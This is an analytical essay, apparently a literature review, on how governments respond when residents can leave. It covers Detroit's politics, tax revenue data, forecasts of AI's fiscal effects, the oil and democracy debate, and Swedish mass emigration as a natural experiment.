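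It is much less clear that Young caused the departures. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that they can't be sure he meant to drive white residents out, and that the growth of suburbs, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility towards him also mattered. Their figures start three years before his election, and one of the deadliest riots in American history had struck the city in 1967. He cut the police force by 20 per cent in 1976, but a city losing taxpayers would have had to cut spending anyway.

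They also argue that a 1982 referendum gave richer residents more reason to leave by raising the city's income tax from 2 to 3 per cent for residents and from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for commuters. But for a resident who kept a job in Detroit, moving to a suburb saved 1.5 per cent of income both before and after the change. The change increased the gain from leaving only for residents who also took a job outside the city.

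Glaeser and Shleifer call their explanations of the contrasting cases conjectural. They suggest that New York's mayors avoided such policies because the city, at 303 square miles, was too hard to move out of, and that Harold Washington avoided them in Chicago because he was already 60 when he took office. The two American cases make the motive plausible, but they don't show how many people left because of it.

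### Power without a way out

Schoppa agrees with Clark and colleagues that people have power when they can leave easily, but he thinks they can also have it when leaving is very hard. People who can't escape a bad policy on their own have more reason to organise against it. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so such a large rise might bring people into the streets, each encouraged by the expectation that others will come. People also organise more easily with neighbours they have known for years, and such ties are stronger where few people move away.

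In support, Schoppa cites a count of at least nineteen countries where protests followed attempts to raise petrol prices after 2006. The count suggests that people protest over things they can't avoid buying, but it doesn't show how often governments gave way.

In Schoppa's account, protest can work without a threat to overthrow anyone because it gives the government information. The dictator can double the water charge, watch, and stop when people begin to organise. Schoppa concludes that governments respond most when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. They respond least in between, where people have alternatives that weaken protest but aren't good enough to support a threat to leave. He reached this conclusion by reasoning rather than from data, and he asks for experiments and observational studies to test it.

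His reply is about people who can't leave, and it helps less if the government doesn't need them either. He describes rulers of farming societies who set up councils to learn how much tax the land would bear, because they hoped to collect taxes again the next year. A government that lived on other revenue would have less reason to find out, though it might still listen to its residents because it feared a revolt or wanted votes.

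The game leaves out one way such people could win. Clark and colleagues ignore the harm that a protest does to the government, on the grounds that the government suffers it whether or not it gives way. That is true of a march that is already over, but not of a blockade that will last until the government gives in. If giving way would spare the government further harm k, it compares L with 1 + L − k and gives way when k is above 1. This holds even if the protesters can't leave and even if L is negative, as long as they would really carry on protesting. A general strike would do little harm to a government that didn't need the strikers' work, so protesters there would need another way to raise k above 1.

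## Budget data and forecasts: what residents pay in, and what AI would change

A government that needs the strikers' work usually needs their taxes too. In rich countries, taxes on people's earnings still supply nearly half of tax revenue. *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) covers the 38 mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2023, social security contributions made up on average 25.5 per cent of their tax revenue and personal income tax 23.7 per cent. Value added tax supplied 20.5 per cent, other taxes on consumption 10.8, corporate income tax 11.9 and property taxes 5.1.

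These categories only roughly match labour, consumption and capital. Personal income tax also falls on dividends, rents and pensions, so labour's true share is somewhat below 49.2 per cent, the sum of the first two figures. Economists also disagree about whether shareholders, workers or customers bear most of a tax on profits. But on any reasonable division, these governments get far more from labour than from capital.

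### One resident's account

These totals don't show which residents' departure would hurt a government's budget. A person's net fiscal contribution depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose a girl costs the government $12,000 a year until she is 20. She then works for 45 years and pays $13,000 a year more than she costs. After she retires at 65, her pension and medical care cost $20,000 a year more than she pays, until she dies at 80. She is a net recipient in 35 of her 80 years, but over her lifetime she pays in $45,000 more than she takes out.

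A government can't recover money it has already spent, so neither account shows whether it should want her to stay. At 20, she has $285,000 in net payments ahead of her. At 55, she will pay in another $130,000 and then cost $300,000, so a government that cared only about money and planned ahead would want her to leave, even though she is still paying in more than she takes out.

Interest at 3 per cent a year also turns the newborn's $45,000 lifetime surplus into a loss of about $37,000, because the government pays for her childhood decades before it collects most of her taxes.

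The accountant also has to divide costs that people share. Orrenius's two estimates of the same immigrants' fiscal impact differed by more than $4,000 per person, depending on whether she charged them for a share of defence and debt interest. Similarly, if the accountant charges a girl's schooling to her parents, they may look like net recipients while she is at school, and she will look like a large contributor later.

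### Why states keep children and pensioners

Governments don't expel everyone who costs them money in a given year. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every developed country supports large groups whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would prevent countries from supporting unproductive people indefinitely.

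A government could have purely financial reasons to keep children, who will pay tax later and whose parents, who pay it now, would leave with them. Its reasons to keep pensioners are less obvious, because their taxpaying years are over. But today's workers pay contributions partly because they expect a pension, and a government that expelled people at 65 would soon start losing 40-year-olds. Pensioners also vote, they often have a legal right to their pensions wherever they live, and most people would think it monstrous to deport their parents.

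Some of these reasons would disappear if AI did the work. The girl's account would no longer include 45 years of paying tax, and the government would have no contributors to reassure by treating the old well. Votes, law and affection would remain. Pensioners are therefore a weaker precedent for a country without work than Trammell and Ho suggest. People too disabled ever to work are a better one, though even they usually have relatives who work and pay tax.

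### Growth that widens the deficit

Automation could strain public finances long before anyone becomes useless to the treasury. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate its effect on the budgets of the 27 EU countries. They start from an identity, in which every term is a share of value added (roughly, the economy's total income):

deficit = E − τ_L·S − τ_K·(1 − S) − τ_C·(1 − E) − other

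E is spending on public services such as schools and hospitals, and S is the share of income that goes to labour. The three τ terms are the tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption. "Other" covers the remaining taxes minus the remaining spending, including pensions. If the rates and "other" stay fixed, then:

change in deficit = (1 + τ_C)·(change in E) − (τ_L − τ_K)·(change in S)

In 2023 EU governments took 37.0 per cent of labour income and 19.6 per cent of capital income. So when one per cent of value added moves from workers to owners of capital, revenue falls by 0.174 per cent of value added.

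In the main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises from about 54 to 59 per cent in the private sector and from about 22 to 25 per cent in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less. Labour's share of income falls from 51.9 per cent by about 4.5 points, close to the fall in the labour share of companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. Bastani and colleagues explore this scenario but do not predict it.

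A fall of 4.5 points reduces revenue by 0.79 per cent of value added. Public services use a lot of labour, so higher wages make them slightly more expensive relative to other goods, which adds another 0.09 points to the deficit. In total, the deficit rises by 0.87 points (the components don't sum exactly because of rounding), while output grows by 12.3 per cent. For comparison, the European Commission expects ageing to add 1.2 per cent of GDP to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

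This result assumes that governments expand public services as people's demand for them grows, by 11.3 per cent in this scenario. If they hold services fixed, output grows by 14 per cent and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. They could also expand services by up to 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit.

Wages rise by 2.8 per cent in this scenario and everyone who wants a job has one. Workers therefore pay more tax, but the economy grows faster than their payments. On these figures, taxes on labour fall from 19.2 to about 17.5 per cent of value added, while taxes on capital rise from 9.4 to about 10.3. At the same rates, labour's share of income would have to drop to about 35 per cent before taxes on capital raised as much as taxes on labour. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe governments that are short of money and still need their residents. They think they probably understate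 the strain, because automation may also put people out of work.

Their other scenarios change who owns the machines and how easily firms can get more of them:

| Assumption | Deficit if services follow demand (points) | Deficit if services stay fixed (points) | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 | +2.8% |
| The stock of capital can't grow | +0.47 | −0.34 | −9 to −10% |
| Foreigners own all the new capital, and owners pay tax where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 | +2.8% |
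| Foreigners own all the new capital, and owners pay tax where the capital is | +0.8 | +0.2 | +2.8% |

Wages rise in the main scenario because firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed price, so they expand and compete for workers. If firms can't get more capital, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall.

Governments could easily offset the larger deficit by limiting increases in pensions and other cash benefits. EU governments pay cash benefits worth 17.6 per cent of value added. In the main scenario, this spending would fall by about 2.0 points if benefits rose only in line with prices, and by about 1.5 points if they rose in line with wages. Either saving exceeds the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. Pensioners could buy as much as before, but their benefits would grow more slowly than the economy. This would be a mild form of the neglect that the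 surplus formula makes possible.

### Wages without a share of the economy

Restrepo (2025) goes much further in *We Won’t be Missed*, assuming that computers can do all economically valuable work, his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages, because using a computer to replace someone means taking it away from other work. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods, she can earn up to $60,000. Average wages in his model are higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

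If such an accountant paid $12,000 in tax and her services cost $9,000, the government would still gain financially by keeping her. But suppose voters expect schools and hospitals to keep pace with the economy. If the cost of her services grows by 3 per cent a year while her wage stays the same, it will exceed her taxes in about ten years. After that, the government would save money if she left, even though she had never lost her job or taken a pay cut.

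### The argument that AI revenue frees the state

Bastani and colleagues leave open how governments would respond to the strain. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues predict that governments would care less about their citizens. They argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They credit this historical argument to Charles Tilly, a scholar of how European states formed. If AI systems produced most economic output, taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on people, and governments would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. This could happen without anyone planning it. In the milder version, elections continue and public services may even improve, but governments lose less by ignoring voters or cutting back civil liberties.

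Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy, which is to tax AI companies and give the money to everyone. Citizens would then rely on payments from a state that no longer depended on their productivity, and the state could threaten to stop paying them. If it paid only residents, anyone who left would lose that income, so people would have less reason to go even if another country would admit them.

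Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue more bluntly in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power, by voting or by credible threats. AI would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that would never tax the pupils' future wages would have no financial reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine expect governments to cut public spending heavily. They also think that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals. The companies could then threaten to move their capital to avoid redistribution, as Hirschman described, after most people had lost any such power.

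The financial part of this argument explains schools better than pensions. In Bastani and colleagues' account, EU governments already spend nearly as much on cash benefits (17.6 per cent of value added) as on all public services (18.3 per cent). Much of the benefit money goes to people who will never pay it back. Some of it reassures current workers, but votes, law and moral conviction presumably explain much of the rest. Drago and Laine assume, without showing it, that powerful actors don't care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". But they concede that incentives influence societies without determining what happens, and that cultures and institutions resist change.

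Automation by itself also would not give governments a large new source of income. At the EU's current tax rates, if labour's share of income fell to 10 per cent, taxes on labour and capital together would drop from 28.6 to 21.3 per cent of value added. To make up the difference, governments would have to raise the tax rate on capital from 19.6 to about 28 per cent. They could probably do this if owners couldn't move their capital or hide their profits. A government that failed to do this would have less revenue as well as little concern for its residents.

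Both works use oil states as their main evidence that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Neither measures how much of a democracy's current behaviour depends on its citizens' taxes.

### Taxes that the state pays itself

If wages shrink, governments may tax spending instead. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, agree with the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue while people still do most of the consuming. They propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models, named after the small pieces of text by which AI companies often charge. They want it passed before governments lose the incentive to look after people. But they expect revenue from AI to weaken that incentive, so the tax itself could weaken it.

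Whether people contribute to a government's finances by paying consumption tax depends on where they get the money they spend. Suppose a woman's only income is a $20,000 government grant, and she spends it all. At the EU's average rate, about 16.4 per cent of spending, she returns $3,280 in consumption tax. If she left, the government would lose that $3,280 but save $20,000. Giving her $16,720 and not taxing her purchases would have the same effect on its budget, so the tax only reduces the value of her grant, and she contributes nothing to the government's finances.

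A state-employed teacher also pays taxes out of money the government gave her, but she taught children in return for it. Her contribution is the teaching, and the treasury could just as well pay her a lower, untaxed salary. By contrast, if a resident who spends dividends from a foreign company leaves, the government loses money it did not supply.

Official revenue figures count all these payments as tax. The OECD separately lists the taxes and contributions that governments pay, such as employers' contributions for civil servants, but this doesn't remove the tax that people pay when they spend their benefits. In the EU, if recipients spent all their cash benefits, about 2.9 per cent of value added would return to governments in this way. That sum is still modest, but in a country where most people lived on grants, taxes on consumption could supply most of the revenue while hardly any resident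 was a net contributor. The government would then appear in the statistics to depend on residents' spending, although it would really depend on whoever paid for the grants.

### Elections

The simplest reply is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter pays tax. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in the American political magazine The Argument, says that if democratic institutions survive, competition for votes will push politicians to share the gains from AI widely. It adds that automation should make sharing easier. Voters now worry that generous benefits discourage work and that the country can't afford them. Both worries weaken if machines do the work and output rises sharply.

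This is a strong reply for citizens of a secure democracy. If most adults lost their wages, a party that proposed to abandon them would probably lose the next election. Pensioners show that people can protect their benefits without earning anything. Drago and Laine partly agree. They cite Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they fear. But they are much less confident than The Argument that democracy will hold.

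Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would matter as much once governments needed people less. Perhaps governments first extended the vote because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Even so, democracy may survive without that need, since constitutions, courts and habits can outlast their causes. It is hard to say how long they would last, because no democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens' work.

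Elections restrain governments by giving residents a voice, but they do little to strengthen the threat to leave, because politicians may be glad to lose an opponent's vote, as in the Curley effect. Resident foreigners who can't vote lack even the protection of elections, and once they stopped paying tax, politicians would gain neither votes nor revenue from keeping them.

People who wanted to leave might also find fewer countries willing to admit them. The Argument predicts that rich countries will turn against immigration if they no longer want foreign workers, because benefits for newcomers would then transfer money from voters to people who don't vote.

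### Citizens who own capital

People who live on dividends can still pay tax. Trammell and Ho compare several ways to spread the income from AI, and rank them by how much control they give people over the capital. A universal basic income gives people cash and leaves the capital with its owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and either pays out the dividends or spends them on services. With "universal basic capital", each citizen owns shares and receives the dividends directly, even if the company moves abroad.

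Only the last of these comes close to restoring the threat Adam Smith described, that an owner can move his capital to another country. A citizen who lives on a state grant, or on a share of a state fund that she forfeits when she leaves, has nothing to take with her. Even a citizen with her own shares might not be a net contributor. Suppose a government spends $9,000 a year on her and taxes capital and consumption at EU rates. She would have to receive and spend about $27,000 a year in dividends for her taxes to cover that spending. At a 5 per cent return, that requires about $550,000 in shares.

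Where she owes the tax matters just as much. If she owes it where she lives, the government breaks even when she leaves, because it loses about $5,400 a year in tax on her dividends and $3,600 in consumption tax but saves the $9,000. If the company pays the tax where its machines run, the government keeps the $5,400 and is better off by that amount when she goes. Governments might prefer to tax capital where it operates because, in Bastani and colleagues' scenarios, doing so limits the rise in the deficit to 0.8 points instead of 2.9 if foreigners own the new capital. A government that protected its budget this way would also have less reason to keep its own shareholders at home.

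Capital might protect people better if they could stop it from working. Trammell and Ho discuss giving each citizen real equipment with a "kill switch" that she could use to shut it down or even destroy it. People without jobs could then do something like going on strike. In the game model, the switches would increase the harm that protesters can do until the government gives in. Trammell and Ho know that the idea sounds cartoonish and fitting such switches to essential infrastructure would be dangerous. They use it mainly to show how much having an income differs from having control.

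Shares also depend on the state to enforce ownership. In Montesquieu's account, merchants were safer than landowners because princes couldn't find their wealth. A government that issued every citizen's shares and kept the register would know what each person owned, and could cancel the shares of anyone who left.

### Labour's share of taxes by late 2026

The latest national figures, which run only to 2024, do not show AI revenue replacing taxes on labour. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 OECD countries with 2024 data (OECD, 2025). Personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of them, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour. In 2023, social security contributions had already grown by 0.7 percentage points as a share of all tax revenue.

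These figures show what revenue governments rely on, but they are weak evidence of how AI is affecting wages. A government that raises the tax rate can collect more from labour even as labour's share of income falls. The figures are also too early to show any effect of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which government revenue resembles that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, which they say get about 30 per cent and 75 per cent of theirs from oil. For AI, the nearest equivalent to oil revenue is corporate tax, which supplied 11.9 per cent of the average OECD country's tax revenue in 2023, slightly less than the year before. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that the average across 135 countries and territories, many of them poorer, has risen from 12.3 per cent in 2000 to 17.3 per cent. Most of that rise came before companies earned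 much from AI.

Tax changes since then are consistent with this. The OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026) finds that several countries are still raising social security contributions or applying them to more income. Several have also introduced measures to attract and keep skilled workers, wealthy people and citizens living abroad.

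## Statistics on governments funded by oil and other rents

The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman, Libya and the United Arab Emirates have at times received more than half of their revenue from oil. Producing oil takes few workers, so these are the closest existing cases to a government funded by the output of machines. Political scientists have mostly studied them to learn why so few became democracies, and have paid less attention to whether such governments mind when people leave.

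### The rentier-state hypothesis

A rent is income beyond the cost of producing what is sold. A rentier state is one funded mainly by income that does not come from its residents' work, such as oil revenue. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern use of the term to Hussein Mahdavy, who applied it in 1970 to states that receive large rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state and that few residents can be involved in producing it. A government that taxed AI companies selling mostly to its own residents would not meet this definition, because the money would come from within the country.

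The rentier-state hypothesis is that oil revenue makes a government less accountable. If the government can tax people lightly or not at all, they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy support with public jobs and favours, and prevent businesses and associations from becoming independent of it. Ross considers two further explanations, that oil revenue may pay for more repression and that growth based on oil may not give people the education and specialised jobs that would help them organise.

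All of this concerns voice rather than exit, but the part about taxes shares an assumption with the theory of exit, that governments make concessions to people whose money they need. Not everyone accepts this assumption. John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but the rebels had not asked for democracy.

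### Oil and democracy in 113 states

Ross tested the hypothesis on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated how the score depended on conditions five years earlier. Leaving out a constant and a term for each year, his main result was:

score = 0.25·(earlier score) − 0.035·oil − 0.046·minerals + 0.92·log(income) − 0.018·Muslims + 1.47·OECD

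Here "oil" is fuel exports and "minerals" is other mineral exports, both as percentages of GDP. "Income" is GDP per person, "Muslims" is the Muslim percentage of the population, and "OECD" is 1 for the OECD's older members and 0 for everyone else. Kuwait's fuel exports were worth about 46 per cent of its GDP in the mid-1990s. At that level, oil alone lowers the predicted score by about 1.5 points.

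New oil also makes a country richer, which pushes the score up. Suppose a country of 20 million people with no oil discovers a field that produces $10 billion of exports a year. The model predicts a net loss after five years of 0.93 points if the country's income was $800 a head before the discovery, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. That fits the hypothesis, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers instead of the state.

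The evidence that oil works through taxes is weaker. Governments that raised an extra 10 per cent of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services scored about 0.2 points higher a year later. When Ross controlled for these taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. The effect of taxes faded when he looked two or three years ahead. Government spending accounted for about 7 per cent of oil's effect and military budgets for about 6 per cent. Ross calls these tests crude, and poor data could hide part of the role of taxes. Still, most of the association between oil and authoritarian rule remains after he allows for how governments raise their money.

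### The dispute over cause

Oil may just happen to lie under countries that would have been undemocratic anyway. When Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. In a footnote, he reports that the effect was no longer significant in a harder test using country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times.

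In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo analysed data going back to 1800 using fixed effects and found no sign that oil or other resources made countries less democratic. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with them about the years before the 1970s. But few of those years could have revealed an effect, because no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949. By 2006, 49 did. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without this much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if the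 threshold is $500 per person. The effect also appears with fixed effects if the model allows it to change around 1980.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. During the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. On this account, oil made little difference to politics until rulers received the revenue. A country whose economy ran on AI systems owned and taxed elsewhere would be more like an oil producer of the 1950s. Its government might lose the taxes that residents used to pay without gaining much revenue from the AI systems.

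Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries can't show by themselves whether resources did any harm. Most became more democratic, but countries without oil did too, and moved further. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't quite prove that oil was the cause, because the gap opened while democracy was spreading through southern Europe, Latin America and then eastern Europe. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross follow as major producers from 1960 border the Persian Gulf. Fixed effects remove permanent differences between countries, but a worldwide trend could still have affected one region less than others.

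Later studies also disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and rights in 61 countries. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had declined for at least ten years. Fifteen years after production peaked, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is better evidence than a comparison of Kuwait with Denmark, because it measures changes within the same countries as they lost oil. The rise is consistent with rulers needing their residents more, but rulers may also have had less money for police.

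According to *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, moderately secure autocracies become more repressive when income from oil and other resources rises, while the most entrenched ones hardly change. In the paper's model, rulers spend the money on buying votes, bullying opponents or outright repression. A ruler who already faces no serious challenge has little reason to spend more on any of these.

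### Emigration from autocracies

*Restraining the Huddled Masses* (Miller and Peters, 2018), the main study of how emigration affects autocracies, points to a source of pressure other than lost taxes. It uses fifty years of data on migration between pairs of countries. Because a government's own policies affect how many people leave, Miller and Peters estimated expected emigration to each destination from geography and from social and economic conditions.

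Countries whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their autocrats restricted emigration. When the expected emigration was mainly economic, autocrats were more likely to stay in power and allowed people to leave more freely. Miller and Peters suggest that such emigration leaves a more loyal population behind and brings in remittances, trade and investment.

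The first pattern is closer to East Germany, since the rulers tried to control departures. The threat to them was contact with democracy abroad, which could strengthen voice at home. The second pattern resembles Hirschman's account of nineteenth-century Europe, where governments were mostly happy to see discontented people leave. The prospect of losing residents does not lead an autocrat to treat them better in either pattern.

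These results are for autocracies in general. The central gap in the statistical evidence is that none of the studies discussed here directly tests whether emigration changes a government's policies less when its revenue does not come from residents. Studies of oil measure what happens to voice and studies of emigration measure what happens when people leave, but testing the theory of exit requires combining the two.

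A hypothetical example shows what such a test would look for. Two dictatorships each have a million residents and a budget of $10 billion, and each saves $6,000 a year on services when a resident leaves. In the first, residents pay $8,000 each in tax a year. In the second, oil supplies most of the budget and residents pay $2,000 each. If 20,000 people leave, the first government loses $40 million a year and the second gains $80 million. If governments respond to financial incentives, only the first should offer its residents something to stay.

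The test could take this form:

change in policy = a + b·M + d·(M × S)

M is expected emigration, estimated using Miller and Peters's method, and S is the average resident's net fiscal contribution. "Policy" could be the quality of schools or the amount of repression, scored so that higher values are better for residents. If emigration affects policy through public finances, d should be positive, meaning that expected emigration improves policy more where residents contribute more.

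Oil's share of government revenue would be a poor substitute for S, since a government can get half its revenue from oil and still collect more from each resident than it spends on her. The comparison would also be difficult because people who receive generous payments from an oil state are probably less inclined to leave. If few of them threaten to go, it is hard to tell whether the government would care.

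### Who receives the rents

*Tyrants and Migrants* (Shin 2017) examines immigration policy in 13 fairly rich autocracies since the Second World War. Shin argues that oil-funded payments to citizens reduce their need to take low-paid work, so the state brings in foreigners to do it. Autocrats without such revenue can't afford these payments, so they support people through jobs instead and restrict immigration to protect those jobs.

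The Gulf monarchies are the best-known example of the first approach. Foreigners do much of the work on temporary permits and can rarely become citizens, while citizens receive public jobs and benefits. Citizens have a reason to keep this arrangement. If the fixed fund in the earlier example, which paid a million residents $10,000 each, also had to pay 500,000 foreign workers, each share would fall to $6,667. If the workers get no share, citizens still receive $10,000 each and also benefit from the workers' labor, such as the roads they build.

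This arrangement separates the people who do the work from the people the government pays. The economy would stop if all the foreign workers left, but any one of them gains little by threatening to leave, because an employer can usually recruit a replacement abroad. They could gain more by leaving together, or if their home countries stopped sending workers until conditions improved.

The citizens are in almost the opposite position, since many pay little tax and cost the state a great deal. A ruler who cared only about money would be glad to see them go. Gulf rulers continue to support them, which suggests that the rulers have other motives. They may value citizens as supporters or as fellow members of a nation, or fear that they would otherwise rebel. If the motive is fear of rebellion, the payments are evidence of the strength of voice but little evidence about exit.

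Bearce and Laks Hutnick, in *Toward an Alternative Explanation for the Resource Curse*, argue that imported labour also helps rulers funded by resource rents avoid democracy. Many countries with valuable resources have too few workers and recruit them abroad. In their account, immigration makes it easier for an autocrat to appease the population with a larger share of the wealth instead of the vote. They find a statistically significant negative relationship between immigration and democratization. If they are right, some of the harm that researchers attribute to oil comes from how oil states use foreign labour. A country where machines did the work could have the same problem without immigration, since the machines would produce wealth and have no claim to a share of it.

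Alaska instead pays a yearly dividend from its oil fund to its residents, who stop receiving it if they move to another state. Alaska can't protect the size of each payment by closing its borders, as a Gulf monarchy can, because other Americans are free to settle there. Like the payments that worry Kulveit and colleagues, the dividend makes residents' threats to leave less believable.

### Norway

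In Ross's table of countries that rely on oil, Norway ranks just above Iran, with fuel exports worth 13.5 per cent of GDP in 1995, compared with 12.0 per cent for Iran in 1983. Yet Ross sees no detectable harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross's own model only partly explains Norway. At Norway's level of exports, oil lowers the predicted democracy score by about half a point, while OECD membership raises it by about 1.5. But the OECD variable only reflects the fact that rich Western democracies are more democratic than other countries with similar incomes, and as Ross says, scholars don't agree on why.

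*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) presents a formal model in which leaders who come to rely on resource revenue before institutions limit their power have little incentive to accept such limits afterwards. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so no leader was free to treat the money as his own.

This is a plausible account of why oil didn't turn Norway into a dictatorship. O'Connor and colleagues take a similar view when they leave Norway, Britain and the United States out of their sample because all three were democratic before they had oil. But without the countries where democracy survived, their sample can't show how far early institutions protect people.

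Norway is also a weaker precedent for a government that doesn't need its residents than it appears. Oil supplies less than a third of its government's revenue, by Drago and Laine's figure, and residents still work and pay tax. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of outside income while still needing its people, but it can't show whether the same institutions would last if oil, or AI, paid for almost everything.

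### What oil states still need

Even the richest oil states need people to run the ports, teach children and guard the palace, a dependence that doesn't appear in their tax accounts. Foreigners can do many of these jobs, but a ruler still needs officials who carry out his orders and soldiers who would defend him against a crowd.

Ross's figures on armies suggest that oil money doesn't remove a government's need for soldiers. Countries with more oil spent a larger share of their income on the military, but oil wasn't significantly linked to the share of the labour force in uniform. Oil may have paid for better weapons or higher wages instead. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, a government could become more independent of its residents than any oil state has been, and the record of oil states would understate the danger.

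Other differences suggest that AI revenue might do less harm than oil revenue. Many oil states had weak institutions and little industry when the money arrived, while the countries best placed to earn large revenues from AI mostly have educated populations, and several are long-established democracies. Ross's estimates imply that the same amount of oil does less harm in a richer country. Nobody can move an oilfield, but AI companies could threaten to leave a country whose government they fund, as Drago and Laine warn.

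## Natural experiments on mass emigration

Hirschman read the lower socialist vote in high-emigration parts of Italy as a sign that the discontented had left, but perhaps socialists were always weak in the poor farming districts that sent the most people abroad. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2018) reports a correlation that points the other way. Among 29 mostly rich countries, those with more emigrants in the United States in 1910 had a larger share of workers in trade unions in 2000. Because both findings are only correlations, they don't establish what emigration caused.

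Emigration will appear to improve government if well-governed towns give people the money and information they need to go abroad, and to worsen it if bad government drives people out. A natural experiment helps when people leave for a reason unrelated to how their town was governed.

### Frost and distance in Sweden

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. The first large wave followed the bad harvests of the 1860s, when frost during the growing season killed crops. Frost alone would be a poor test of emigration's effects, because a ruined harvest also affects a town's finances and health. Karadja and Prawitz therefore combined it with distance from Gothenburg and Malmö, the ports that handled more than 95 per cent of emigrants. A farmer who lost his crop could reach a ship more cheaply if he lived near one of these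 ports. They asked whether frost changed politics more near the ports than far from them.

Some invented figures show how the method works:

| Type of municipality | Emigrated | Joined the labour movement |
|---|---|---|
| Near a port, with frost | 32% | 9% |
| Near a port, without frost | 20% | 5% |
| Far from a port, with frost | 14% | 6% |
| Far from a port, without frost | 12% | 4% |

Frost adds 12 points to emigration near the port and 2 points far away, a difference of 10. It adds 4 points to membership near the port and 2 far away, a difference of 2. If the extra emigration is the only reason for the extra members, each point of emigration adds 0.2 points of membership.

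An increase of one standard deviation in the combined measure of frost and closeness to a port raised emigration over the whole period by 14 per cent. The frosts of the 1860s could keep affecting emigration long afterwards because emigrants sent for their relatives, and up to half of all travellers used prepaid tickets from America. Frost outside the growing season, which kills no crops, had no clear effect on emigration or politics.

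Karadja and Prawitz estimate that doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of the labour movement (unions and the Social Democratic Party) by 2.3 percentage points between 1900 and 1920, and welfare spending per person in 1919 by 40 per cent of the average. They appear to treat an increase of one natural-log unit as a doubling, but it is an increase of 172 per cent. An exact doubling would raise membership by about 1.6 points and welfare spending by about 28 per cent of the average, which are still large effects.

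A 10 per cent increase in emigration raised the left's vote share by 1.2 points and turnout by 0.8 points in national elections between 1911 and 1921. It also raised participation in the 1909 general strike by 0.32 points. An effect on left-wing voting was still visible in elections between 1998 and 2014.

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) disputes these results in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, arguing that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data. This would hardly change the estimates if the same share were missing everywhere, but they would be wrong if the share varied with frost and distance from the ports. Karadja and Prawitz (2020) reply in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* that his own test contradicts his argument and that two tests of their own show no such bias.

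In the version he published in 2022, according to Stockholm University's summary, Pettersson-Lidbom argues that the results do not hold with better control variables, a better measure of emigration, or statistics that allow for places sharing the same shock. The last objection is serious because the study covers about 2,400 municipalities but takes its frost readings from only 32 weather stations, so it contains far fewer independent experiments than it seems to. The Swedish effect is plausible, but economists haven't settled whether it is real.

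### Bargaining power for those who stay

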